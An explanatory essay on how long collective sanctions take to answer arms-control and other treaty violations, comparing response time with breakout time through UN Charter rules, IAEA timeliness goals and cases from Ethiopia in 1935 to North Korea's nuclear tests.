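# How fast collective sanctions can answer treaty violations, and whether they could enforce an agreement on AI

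## Collective sanctions and the time they have to work

Collective sanctions are economic, financial, trade or diplomatic penalties that several states impose together on another state or group, through an international body or as a coalition. One use is to enforce arms-control treaties, in which states promise to limit or give up certain weapons and often accept inspections. No police force enforces these treaties, but a state harmed by a breach can protest, stop observing the treaty, rearm, threaten force, or persuade other states to join in sanctions. Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on collective sanctions, although no binding agreement between states yet limits the development of the most advanced AI systems.

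Collective sanctions take time because other states must notice the violation, agree that it took place, choose a penalty and put it into force. The violator can carry on in the meantime, and if it reaches its goal first, for example by finishing a nuclear weapon, it is too late for sanctions to prevent that, though they can still punish the violator.

### Iklé's question

Around 1960, much of the debate on arms control was about how to detect cheating, especially under a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this neglected the harder problem of how to respond to a violation once it was detected. In January 1961 he published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) quotes the article's central claim that even a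 very high chance of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Iklé (1960) listed four reactions a violator might face: the displeasure of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, and measures that go beyond restoration. He expected little of world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions had a place but would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also predicted that governments would find sanctions hard to keep up, because the injured country would have other long-term policies that mattered more to it than a breach it could no longer prevent.

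Iklé also thought restoration alone was a weak deterrent. A violator gains if it escapes detection, and if caught it merely returns to the position it would have held without the treaty. He therefore wanted the injured states to be visibly ready to do more than restore the balance, which meant spending more on defence and accepting the risks of a sharper arms race. Such punishment also burdens the states that impose it, so a would-be violator will ask whether they are willing to carry it out.

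Forty years later, Roberts noted that the United States had joined more than thirty arms-control measures, many of them multilateral, and that states had set up permanent bodies to deal with compliance, which Iklé had not foreseen. Roberts left open whether this improved the outlook, which he thought depended on whether the major powers saw enough of a stake in arms control to cooperate against violators. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) still described Iklé's problem as unsolved.

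### Who may impose sanctions

The UN Security Council has the widest powers. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Council determines whether a situation amounts to a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as partly or completely cutting off economic relations, transport and communications, and severing diplomatic ties. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, so a binding sanctions resolution also binds states that oppose it and states that never joined the treaty in question. Before the Council can impose sanctions over a breach of an arms-control treaty, it must make the political judgement that the breach is a threat to the peace.

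The UN Charter sets no waiting period or deadline for sanctions. Article 28 requires the Security Council to be able to function continuously, and Article 40 allows it to call for provisional measures, such as a halt to the disputed activity, before it decides on anything stronger. Legally, the Council could go from a complaint to binding sanctions within a day. The delay comes when its members have to agree. Under Article 27, sanctions need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council deals with peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but this rule does not extend to sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII. A permanent member could therefore veto sanctions against an ally, or against itself if it broke a treaty.

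Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly can recommend measures by a two-thirds majority, but its recommendations are not binding. Article 12 also bars it from making recommendations on a matter that the Security Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them.

Regional bodies such as the European Union and the African Union also impose sanctions. Article 53 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise "enforcement action" by regional organisations, but in practice many governments take this to cover military force and not trade or financial measures. A coalition of states can also act on its own authority, with each member freezing assets or stopping exports under its national law. No veto can block such a coalition, but its sanctions bind only its members, so the violator may find other suppliers. A state is generally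 free to refuse trade that it has not promised. If its sanctions would break a trade agreement or another obligation, it has to justify them as a countermeasure. International law allows a directly injured state to take countermeasures, but it is less clear whether other states may do so.

Many violations directly injure only a few states, which limits who will join in sanctions. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, showed little more than a limited political interest in North Korea's violations. East Asian states cared just as little about Iraq's.

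### Why treaty bodies refer violations

Two treaty bodies do most of the world's weapons inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both can investigate and make findings, but their own penalties are mild. The IAEA's Board of Governors can cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of material the agency supplied. It can also recommend that the General Conference of all member states suspend a violator's membership privileges, which takes a two-thirds majority. For anything stronger, the Board reports the state to the Security Council. The OPCW's member states can also suspend a violator's rights under the convention, recommend collective measures to one another, and bring grave cases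 before the Council. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and a party that suspects a violation can complain directly to the Council. Roberts calls the Council the court of last resort under all three agreements.

This division of labour exists partly because an inspectorate cannot close markets or freeze bank accounts. Governments can, and only the Security Council can require all of them to act. The arrangement also suits governments that want to choose the penalty themselves. But it adds a step, because a finding in Vienna or The Hague starts a second negotiation in New York.

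A treaty can avoid that second negotiation by setting the penalty in advance. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to sell certain chemicals, which are used in industry as well as in weapons, to states that have not joined. The ban applies without a vote on each case, but it is directed at non-members rather than at members who cheat.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers a further remedy when a party commits a material breach, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty is multilateral, the other parties can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, as it can under a disarmament treaty, any other party may suspend its own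 obligations. It must give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. These remedies free the other parties to do what the violator is already doing. This is restoration in Iklé's terms, which he considered weak as a deterrent. It also relaxes the obligations of the states that kept the treaty.

### The five stages of a response

The time from the start of a violation until countermeasures take effect, the response time, has five parts:

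response time = detection + finding + decision + implementation + effect

Detection, the time until another state or an inspector notices a violation, can be long even under a treaty with intrusive inspections. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister 2005) describes a case under the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had to eliminate its SS-23 missiles by 1 November 1989. The United States learned only in early 1990 that three Eastern European countries held a total of 72 SS-23s, and only because East Germany publicly stated that it was scrapping its own.

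A finding is the formal decision that a party has broken the agreement. In the SS-23 case, the US government took until September 1991 to conclude that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the treaty's rules on elimination, well over a year after it learned of the missiles. The delay was partly legal, since the Soviet Union said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty entered into force, and the three countries that received them were not parties to it. But a hasty finding can be wrong, as another of Hafemeister's cases shows. In 1987, six US agencies split three to three over whether Soviet underground explosions had probably exceeded the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The answer depended on a correction for the difference in geology between the American and Soviet test sites, and the value then in use was much too low. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a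 "likely" violation. American and Soviet scientists took direct measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. If sanctions had followed automatically from the accusation, they would have punished the Soviet Union because of an error in the geological correction.

Nuclear inspectors plan for false alarms. According to its 2001 *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA usually sets the probability of one at 5 percent or less in each statistical test it runs on a plant's nuclear material accounts. Even at that rate, many tests will produce some false alarms, and inspectors need time to investigate them.

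Disputes over evidence tend to resurface at the decision stage, when a council or coalition chooses the penalty. Roberts says the United States lost credibility with its allies in the 1980s when it failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds a more cynical explanation, that governments may find it more convenient to argue with Washington about the evidence than to agree to punitive measures.

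Governments then implement the decision by writing it into national law and instructing customs officers and banks. The last stage, effect, depends on the type of sanction. A denial measure withholds something the violation needs, such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and takes effect when the violator's stock runs out. A measure that only penalizes the violator has to hurt enough, for long enough, to change its government's mind.

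The five stages can overlap. Officials can draft national orders while diplomats are still negotiating, for example, which shortens the total response time. Sanctions can stop a violation only if the response time is shorter than the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs, counted from the start of the violation, to reach a result that others can no longer undo. A long delay in either detection or the council's deliberation can therefore make sanctions too late, even if the other stage is fast.

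### Attempts to define timely detection

American officials turned this comparison into a test for treaties. At the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, the former ambassador Paul Nitze, as quoted by Hafemeister, said effective verification meant that the United States would detect any militarily significant breach of the treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". His test covers every step up to the response, but it sets no number of days and doesn't require detecting every breach. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition at the hearings on the START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, and added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

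Much then depends on what counts as "militarily significant", and people who looked at the same Soviet record disagreed. *The Verification Issue*, a Reagan-era paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, held that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and gave the SS-25 missile as a leading example. Hafemeister, who worked on treaty ratification for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, accepts that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear-cut violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but says it had no military significance for shooting down American missiles. He says six violations of the INF Treaty also had no military significance, and attributes them mostly to sloppiness and disagreement over procedures.

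The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each type of nuclear material, which is the time a state would need to turn it into the metal components of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It excludes the time for transport and final assembly. The agency uses the conversion time to set a timeliness goal, its target for how quickly to detect the sudden diversion of a "significant quantity". That is roughly enough material for one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the following values.

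| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Longer goals may apply in states where the IAEA has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities exist. The 2022 edition of the agency's glossary keeps the same conversion times. It defines detection time as the time available to detect a step toward a weapon, and it describes performance targets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given period.

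The one-month goal for metal is much longer than the estimated conversion time of 7–10 days. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished components in ten days, about three weeks before the month ended. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the conversion estimate against the Hiroshima bomb and calculated that Los Alamos made its last uranium components in nine days or less. He therefore accepted the estimate and found the one-month goal puzzling. His larger complaint was that even a month is too short for the agency's staff to write a report, for the Board of Governors to take it to the Security Council, and for diplomatic pressure to stop the programme.

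Cochran also doubted that inspectors meet the goals. He wrote that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals imply. He also estimated that the operator of a large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel could remove one bomb's worth in about a month without anyone noticing, because the normal margin of error in the plant's accounts is so wide.

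The IAEA's targets thus cover only the first of the five stages, and they allow detection to take most or all of the time that a prepared violator would need. This matters less if the purpose of inspection is to discourage states from trying, which is how the agency describes it. According to its 2022 glossary, safeguards deter states through the risk of early detection, and deterrence can be expected to grow with the agency's ability to detect. Iklé's objection applies directly to that claim, since a greater risk of detection deters a government only if it dislikes what happens after detection.

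### Deterrence and interruption

Sanctions can deter a violation or interrupt one already under way, and how fast they must work depends on the purpose. To interrupt a violation, they have to take effect before breakout, while they can still stop it from reaching its result. A deterrent penalty may come later, provided that the would-be violator believes beforehand that it will come and will outweigh the gain.

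One hypothetical state needs twelve months to build a bomb, the upper end of the IAEA's estimate for low-enriched uranium. Another needs two weeks because it has separated plutonium in storage and every facility it requires. Both face the same council, which takes six weeks from the first report of a violation to a vote on sanctions.

The council has a fair chance of interrupting the state that needs twelve months. If inspectors notice after three months, the council votes in about the nineteenth week, which leaves some 33 weeks for governments to apply the sanctions and for the sanctions to work. An export ban on centrifuge parts could well slow the programme in that time if the state still depends on imports. General economic pressure might not change the state's policy so soon. The time left for sanctions also depends heavily on detection. If inspectors checked this material only once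 a year, they could arrive after the work was finished, and the council's speed would make no difference.

Sanctions that start only after the violation cannot realistically stop the state that needs two weeks. It would finish a month before the council voted, even if inspectors reported the violation within an hour. A council that took one week would hardly do better, because governments would have only seven days left to apply the sanctions, and an export ban would not slow a violator that already has everything it needs.

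Sanctions that come too late to interrupt a violation might still deter it. If a state expects to lose years of trade, a six-week delay at the start barely changes the expected loss. Its decision depends more on whether it believes that other states will vote for the sanctions and then keep them up, and Iklé's doubts apply most strongly here. Once the bomb exists, the sanctioning states can no longer prevent it. Their exporters will press for a return to normal business, and the violator can bargain with its new weapon. A government that foresees this may give the threat little weight. One that cares little about economic loss, Iklé's adventurous violator, may ignore the threat, and sanctions would help against such a government only if they could interrupt the violation.

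A violator can also partly choose its own breakout time. If a treaty permits large stocks of material and spare plant capacity, a government can lawfully build them up for years and start the violation only when two weeks of work remain. By then the council has too little time to interrupt the work and can only threaten the state. Negotiators can guard against this by capping stocks and capacity so that breakout always takes longer than the response. Small breaches of the caps then deserve the attention Baker wanted for marginal violations, because each one shortens the time left to respond even when it adds nothing to the violator's arsenal.

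## How long collective sanctions have taken to agree

Negotiators who want breakout to take longer than the response need to estimate how long the response will take, and past cases vary widely. The Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Council's first sanctions on North Korea came more than thirteen years after the IAEA found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement, which lets the agency inspect the country's nuclear material.

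Much of the difference comes from when the count begins. Inspectors or intelligence agencies may suspect a violation for years before a public event, such as a nuclear test, forces governments to decide whether to impose sanctions. A count from this forcing event covers little more than the decision stage. A count from the first known violation comes closer to the full response time, although the violation may have begun earlier. The table gives both intervals for six cases, each ending on the day governments agreed on sanctions, even if the sanctions took effect later.

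| Case | Kind of violation | First known violation | Forcing event | First collective sanctions | From first known violation | From forcing event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia | Invasion | Clash at Walwal, 5 December 1934 | Invasion, 3 October 1935 | League of Nations, 11 October 1935 | 10 months | 8 days |
| Iraq in Kuwait | Invasion | Invasion, 2 August 1990 | The same | Security Council, 6 August 1990 | 4 days | 4 days |
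| North Korea | Arms control | IAEA finding, 1 April 1993 | First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Security Council, 14 October 2006 | 13 years 6 months | 5 days |
| Iran | Arms control | Disclosure of secret plants, 14 August 2002 | Broken seals at Natanz, 10 January 2006 | Security Council, 23 December 2006 | 4 years 4 months | 11 months |
| Russia in Ukraine | Invasion | Recognition of two breakaway regions, 21 February 2022 | Invasion, 24 February 2022 | Coalition, from 22 February 2022 | 1 day | Same day |
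| Russia and the INF Treaty | Arms control | Suspected missile tests from 2008 | US accusation, July 2014 | None | No sanctions agreed | No sanctions agreed |

### Three invasions

Italian and Ethiopian troops fought at the wells of Walwal in December 1934. Ethiopia complained to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, in January 1935, nine months before Italy invaded. Arbitrators concluded in September that neither side was to blame for the clash. By then Italy was openly shipping an army to East Africa, but the League had not yet formally judged any of Italy's actions a violation.

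Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later the League's Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and on 11 October a committee of member states proposed an arms embargo. By 19 October the committee had added bans on lending to Italy, buying Italian goods and selling Italy certain raw materials. Governments brought the trade measures into force on 18 November, more than six weeks after the invasion. Under Article 16 of the Covenant, members had promised to cut all trade and financial ties immediately with any member that went to war illegally, but in 1921 they had agreed that each government would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred. League members never agreed to stop selling Italy oil, which its army needed most, and Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936.

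The Security Council passed Resolution 660 within hours of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, condemning the invasion and demanding a withdrawal. Four days later, it passed Resolution 661, which cut off almost all trade with Iraq. The vote for the embargo was 13 to 0, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The Soviet Union had long been Iraq's main arms supplier, but on 3 August its foreign minister joined the US Secretary of State in calling for a halt to arms deliveries. Iraq had occupied Kuwait in about two days, before the embargo began, so the embargo could only press it to leave.

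In 2022 Russia could veto any UN sanctions on itself, and the United States, the European Union, Britain and several allies acted as a coalition. On 21 February Russia recognised two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine as states. The coalition announced limited sanctions the next day and much heavier ones when Russia invaded on 24 February. Two days later, its leaders agreed to disconnect several Russian banks from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, and to stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves. Russia meanwhile vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the invasion, on which China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *United Nations Security Council (UNSC)*. The veto did not delay the coalition's sanctions, because the coalition had never planned to wait for the Council.

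Sanctions on Russia look slower if the count begins with its seizure of Crimea in 2014. The European Union relied mainly on travel bans and asset freezes for the next four months. On 17 July a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, and twelve days later EU governments agreed to restrict Russian banks' access to capital and to ban sales of arms and some oil technology.

### Iran, 2002 to 2006

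In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The secrecy alone may not have broken Iran's safeguards agreement, because the rules then in force required Iran to give design information on a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived. But the disclosure led to inspections, and by mid-2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had failed to report imported uranium and some of its work with that uranium.

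The IAEA's Board of Governors could have made a formal finding of non-compliance that autumn. It held back because Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a referral to the UN Security Council might have ended the talks. The Board made the finding only in September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium, and it still postponed the report to the Security Council. On 10 January 2006 Iran broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz to restart enrichment work, and on 4 February the Board voted to report Iran to the Council.

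The Council started with a statement by its president in March. In July it demanded that Iran suspend enrichment by 31 August, and Iran refused. On 23 December the Council adopted Resolution 1737, the first to impose sanctions. It banned supplies for enrichment and certain other nuclear and missile work, and froze the assets of listed people and companies. The finding came three years and one month after the disclosure, the referral four months after the finding, and the sanctions ten and a half months after the referral.

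These figures also depend heavily on the choice of forcing event. If the missed deadline of 31 August counts as the event, the Council took 114 days instead of eleven months. The earlier time was not all wasted, since Iran had stopped enriching uranium during much of the negotiation.

### North Korea before the first sanctions

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992. The treaty requires states to conclude such agreements within eighteen months, so the delay was arguably itself a violation (Mutalov 2025, *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*).

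Inspections began after North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), inspectors soon noticed that the declared plutonium did not match the nuclear waste, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold waste, and North Korea refused. On 9 February 1993 the agency's Director General formally requested a special inspection of both sites.

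The Board gave North Korea a last chance in a resolution on 25 February. Mutalov says the Board deliberately left out the word "non-compliance" because that finding would have obliged it to report the case to the Security Council. North Korea nevertheless announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. In the IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993), the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and added that it could not verify that the country had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. This finding came only 51 days after the request for a special inspection.

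The case then went to the Security Council, which acted more slowly. The Council's president expressed concern on 8 April, and on 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which "called upon" North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply. Mutalov reads this wording as non-binding because governments generally treat only stronger verbs, such as "decides", as creating obligations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect.

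For the next year North Korea let inspectors maintain their equipment but not carry out full inspections. In May 1994 it removed the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon so quickly that the IAEA could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history, which might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. On 10 June the Board suspended non-medical technical assistance to North Korea, one of the few penalties it could impose itself. Three days later North Korea left the agency. The United States had begun to circulate proposals for phased sanctions when former President Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the programme, and the sanctions never came to a vote.

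Carter's visit led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors and deliveries of heavy fuel oil. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States announced in October 2002 that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The consortium that supplied the oil stopped deliveries. On 22 December North Korea began to cut the agency's seals and disable its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave.

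In January 2003 North Korea left the NPT, claiming it owed only one more day of notice because 89 days had already passed in 1993. The IAEA reported the country to the Security Council again, but the Council only expressed concern. According to Mutalov, it refrained from sanctions to leave room for diplomacy. China then hosted the Six-Party Talks, in which North Korea agreed in September 2005 to give up its nuclear programmes, but the parties did not carry out the agreement.

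On 5 July 2006 North Korea launched several missiles, including a long-range one. Ten days later the Council adopted Resolution 1695, which required North Korea to halt its missile programme and asked other states to prevent transfers that could help it. Mutalov says Russia and China insisted that the resolution not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter because they feared the United States would use it to justify acting alone. In early October North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon. On 6 October the Council warned it not to, and on 9 October it carried out the test. On 14 October the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which included an embargo on heavy weapons, a ban on luxury goods, asset freezes and a committee to supervise the sanctions.

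The Agreed Framework was in force for about eight of the thirteen and a half years, so the whole period should not be counted against the Council. Mutalov says most observers credit the agreement with closing off the plutonium route to a bomb, although it failed to prevent the enrichment programme. Outside those eight years, a little under five and a half years passed without sanctions, including the four after the inspectors left, when North Korea went from a frozen programme to a working device.

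The five-day response in October 2006 is therefore poor evidence that the Council can stop a violation in progress. The nuclear test that forced the decision was also North Korea's breakout. By the time all the Council's members were willing to act, they could no longer prevent a North Korean bomb and could only try to limit the arsenal that followed.

### The response to each later test

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions after each one. The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* matches the early resolutions to the events that led to them, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament, 2017* does the same for the last ones. The following intervals are based on those two sources and the resolution dates in the Korea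 Economic Institute's *U.N. Sanctions Against North Korea*.

| Nuclear test | Resolution and date | Interval | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718, 14 October 2006 | 5 days | Heavy weapons, luxury goods, asset freezes |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874, 12 June 2009 | 18 days | Wider arms embargo, cargo inspections, financial services |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094, 7 March 2013 | 23 days | Tighter financial restrictions |
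| 6 January 2016 | 2270, 2 March 2016 | 56 days | Inspection of all cargo, limits on mineral exports |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321, 30 November 2016 | 82 days | Cap on coal exports, ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375, 11 September 2017 | 8 days | Limits on oil imports, ban on textile exports |

The Council also responded to some missile launches. It acted 41 days after a long-range rocket launch in December 2012. In 2017 it acted 32 days after the first test of an intercontinental missile, on 4 July, and 24 days after another on 28 November. The resolution that followed the November launch gave governments two years to send home all North Koreans earning income in their countries.

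Each interval covers only the time the Council took to add measures to an existing system. After 2006 the Council had a sanctions committee, a list of banned goods and an accepted legal basis, and from 2009 it also had a panel of experts to investigate evasion. A first set of sanctions on a new violator would start without any of these.

### The vetoes and the monitoring team outside the UN

In Resolution 2397 of December 2017, the Security Council decided that it would act to restrict North Korea's oil supplies further if the country tested another nuclear weapon or launched another intercontinental missile. Any new restriction would still need another vote. North Korea launched such a missile on 24 March 2022. The United States drafted a resolution to lower the limits on oil, and thirteen members voted for it on 26 May, but China and Russia vetoed it.

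In March 2024, Russia's next veto ended the UN's independent monitoring of sanctions on North Korea by blocking the renewal of the expert panel's mandate. The panel had worked since June 2009 and reported twice a year, according to the record of a UN Security Council meeting, *Non-proliferation/Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025). Its mandate ran out on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

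In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's reporting from outside the UN. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, came out on 29 May 2025, almost fifteen months after the panel's last one. A second report in October 2025 covered cybercrime and North Korean IT workers abroad.

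The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared on 16 September 2026. It estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and that they earned its government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The evidence comes from the member governments and public sources. Before publication, the team notified 35 countries, gave them a chance to respond, and printed replies that contained substantive new information, but no neutral body checked the result. North Korea rejected the report as illegal and called its labour programme legitimate, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026).

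Some members of the team acted quickly on its findings. By 28 October, six weeks after the third report, the European Union, Australia and the United States had imposed new sanctions on people and organisations connected with North Korea's overseas workers, cyber operations and cooperation with Russia. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026), these sanctions were based on the team's reporting. They did not need a vote in the UN Security Council, but they do not bind China or Russia, where the team believes most of the workers are.

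The official system has meanwhile become weaker. *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes sharp divisions over North Korea and says some members do not treat the team as having the authority of a body with a Council mandate. The Council's members had also failed to agree on a chair for the sanctions committee. The post was still vacant in late November, and Latvia was standing in as that month's president of the Council, according to VOA's Korean-language report *유엔 안보리, 대북제재 이행 비공개 논의…감시 체계 공백 장기화*. The eleven states had asked the committee in September to examine their evidence. The committee still does some routine work, and in November it amended the sanctions-list entry for a North Korean company involved in sending workers abroad.

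### The INF Treaty, a dispute without a council

The INF Treaty had only two sides, and no outside body could make a finding or impose a penalty. The parties could discuss compliance in a commission, but it could not decide anything unless both sides agreed. US officials came to believe that in 2008 Russia had begun testing a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. They first raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied the charge throughout and made accusations of its own, chiefly about American missile-defence launchers in Europe.

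The United States was slow to share its evidence, partly to protect its intelligence sources, and did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017. That December it restricted exports to two Russian companies that had worked on the missile, but its allies did not adopt the sanction as a group. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in violation in December 2018, more than four years after the American accusation. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice to withdraw. The treaty ended on 2 August, about eleven years after the first suspected tests.

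By then Russia had deployed the missile, and the United States had regained the right to build similar ones. The response achieved only restoration, in Iklé's sense. No council was involved, so no state could veto the response, but it was no faster because the United States still had to convince its allies and decide whether the treaty was worth keeping.

### Why some decisions were faster

Much of the gap between the two intervals in the first table comes from how visible the violations were. It was clear without inspections that Italy, Iraq and Russia had sent armies across borders. In the arms-control cases, the evidence came from plutonium residues, procurement records or secret intelligence, and governments could dispute what it meant. Iran's plants were public knowledge from August 2002, but governments argued for years over what their existence proved. But visibility cannot explain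 why the Council took as little as 5 days and as long as 82 to respond to North Korea's nuclear tests, since seismic stations recorded all six explosions within minutes.

The alignment of the great powers largely determined whether the Council acted at all. In 1990 the Soviet Union broke with its client Iraq. China protected North Korea from sanctions in the early 1990s but voted for them in 2006, after North Korea conducted a nuclear test despite a public warning that China had supported. By 2022 the United States and Russia were on opposite sides of a war, and North Korea later supplied Russia with weapons. Alignment is easy to overuse as an explanation, because observers often infer it from the vote it is supposed to explain. It also explains little of the difference in speed before 2018, because every sanctions resolution on North Korea up to then passed unanimously.

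A text prepared beforehand can save time. The coalition against Russia had spent the winter of 2021–22 drafting sanctions, which is why it could announce so many within three days. The Council was also partly prepared in October 2006. Its members had negotiated Resolution 1695 in July, and three days before the test they agreed on a statement warning that a test would endanger peace and security (UN 2006). But preparation did not help in 2016. After the September test that year, the Council announced that it would start work on a resolution immediately (NTI). It could build on five earlier sets of sanctions but still needed 82 days, the longest of the six intervals.

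Harsher sanctions do not always take longer to agree, since the near-total embargo on Iraq took only four days. The time seems to depend on the cost to a state whose consent is necessary. The first sanctions on North Korea hardly affected China's trade, and the text ruled out military action as a concession to China and Russia, according to the newspaper Dawn. In 2016 the negotiations turned to coal, North Korea's main export, which went almost entirely to China. The United States and China spent most of the 56 days after the January test negotiating the text between themselves before the rest of the Council received it. The autumn negotiations were about closing an exemption for coal in the first 2016 text.

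The quick decision of September 2017 fits the same pattern. The United States first proposed a complete oil embargo and an asset freeze on Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, but dropped both within a week in return for Chinese and Russian votes. China had also already made its largest concession a month earlier, when it accepted a full ban on North Korean coal.

After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the European Union took longer to agree on the sanctions that cost its members more. It agreed on financial sanctions within days, but adopted a ban on most Russian oil only on 3 June, 99 days after the invasion. Even then, the ban had long transition periods and exempted pipeline oil, on which Hungary depended. The violator, the coalition and the evidence were the same in both decisions, but the oil ban was more expensive for members. The League had also faced the problem of agreeing on costly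 sanctions in 1935, and never solved it.

There are too few cases for a statistical test, and the causes often change together, as in September 2017, when North Korea's largest nuclear test came just after the Council had finished another resolution. Still, the harm to the states whose votes are needed explains the differences in timing better than visibility or preparation does. For an arms-control violation, the sanctions most likely to hurt the violator may therefore also take the longest to agree, because they often cut off trade with its largest partners.

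### Cases that never reached a vote

A table of completed decisions makes collective sanctions look faster than they are, because it omits the slowest cases, in which governments have not yet agreed or never will. A table of Security Council sanctions compiled in 2005 would have had no entry for North Korea, although twelve years had passed since the IAEA's finding. Similarly, half of North Korea's six nuclear tests led to new sanctions within 18 days, but that figure leaves out every missile launch since 2017, none of which had led to a new sanctions resolution by late 2026.

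The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq for using chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. In March 1984, experts sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian troops, in violation of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Council issued condemnations, but Iraq went on using the weapons until 1988. In 1990, the Council imposed an embargo on the same government four days after it invaded Kuwait.

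Between 1991 and 2011, the IAEA's Board found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Only the findings on North Korea and Iran led to new Security Council sanctions. Iraq was already under an embargo. Romania and Libya had disclosed their own violations and were cooperating, so sanctions would have served little purpose. The Council took no action on the finding against Syria. Such sanctions were even rarer during the Cold War, when Mutalov counts apartheid South Africa as the only proliferating state against which the Council adopted restrictive measures.

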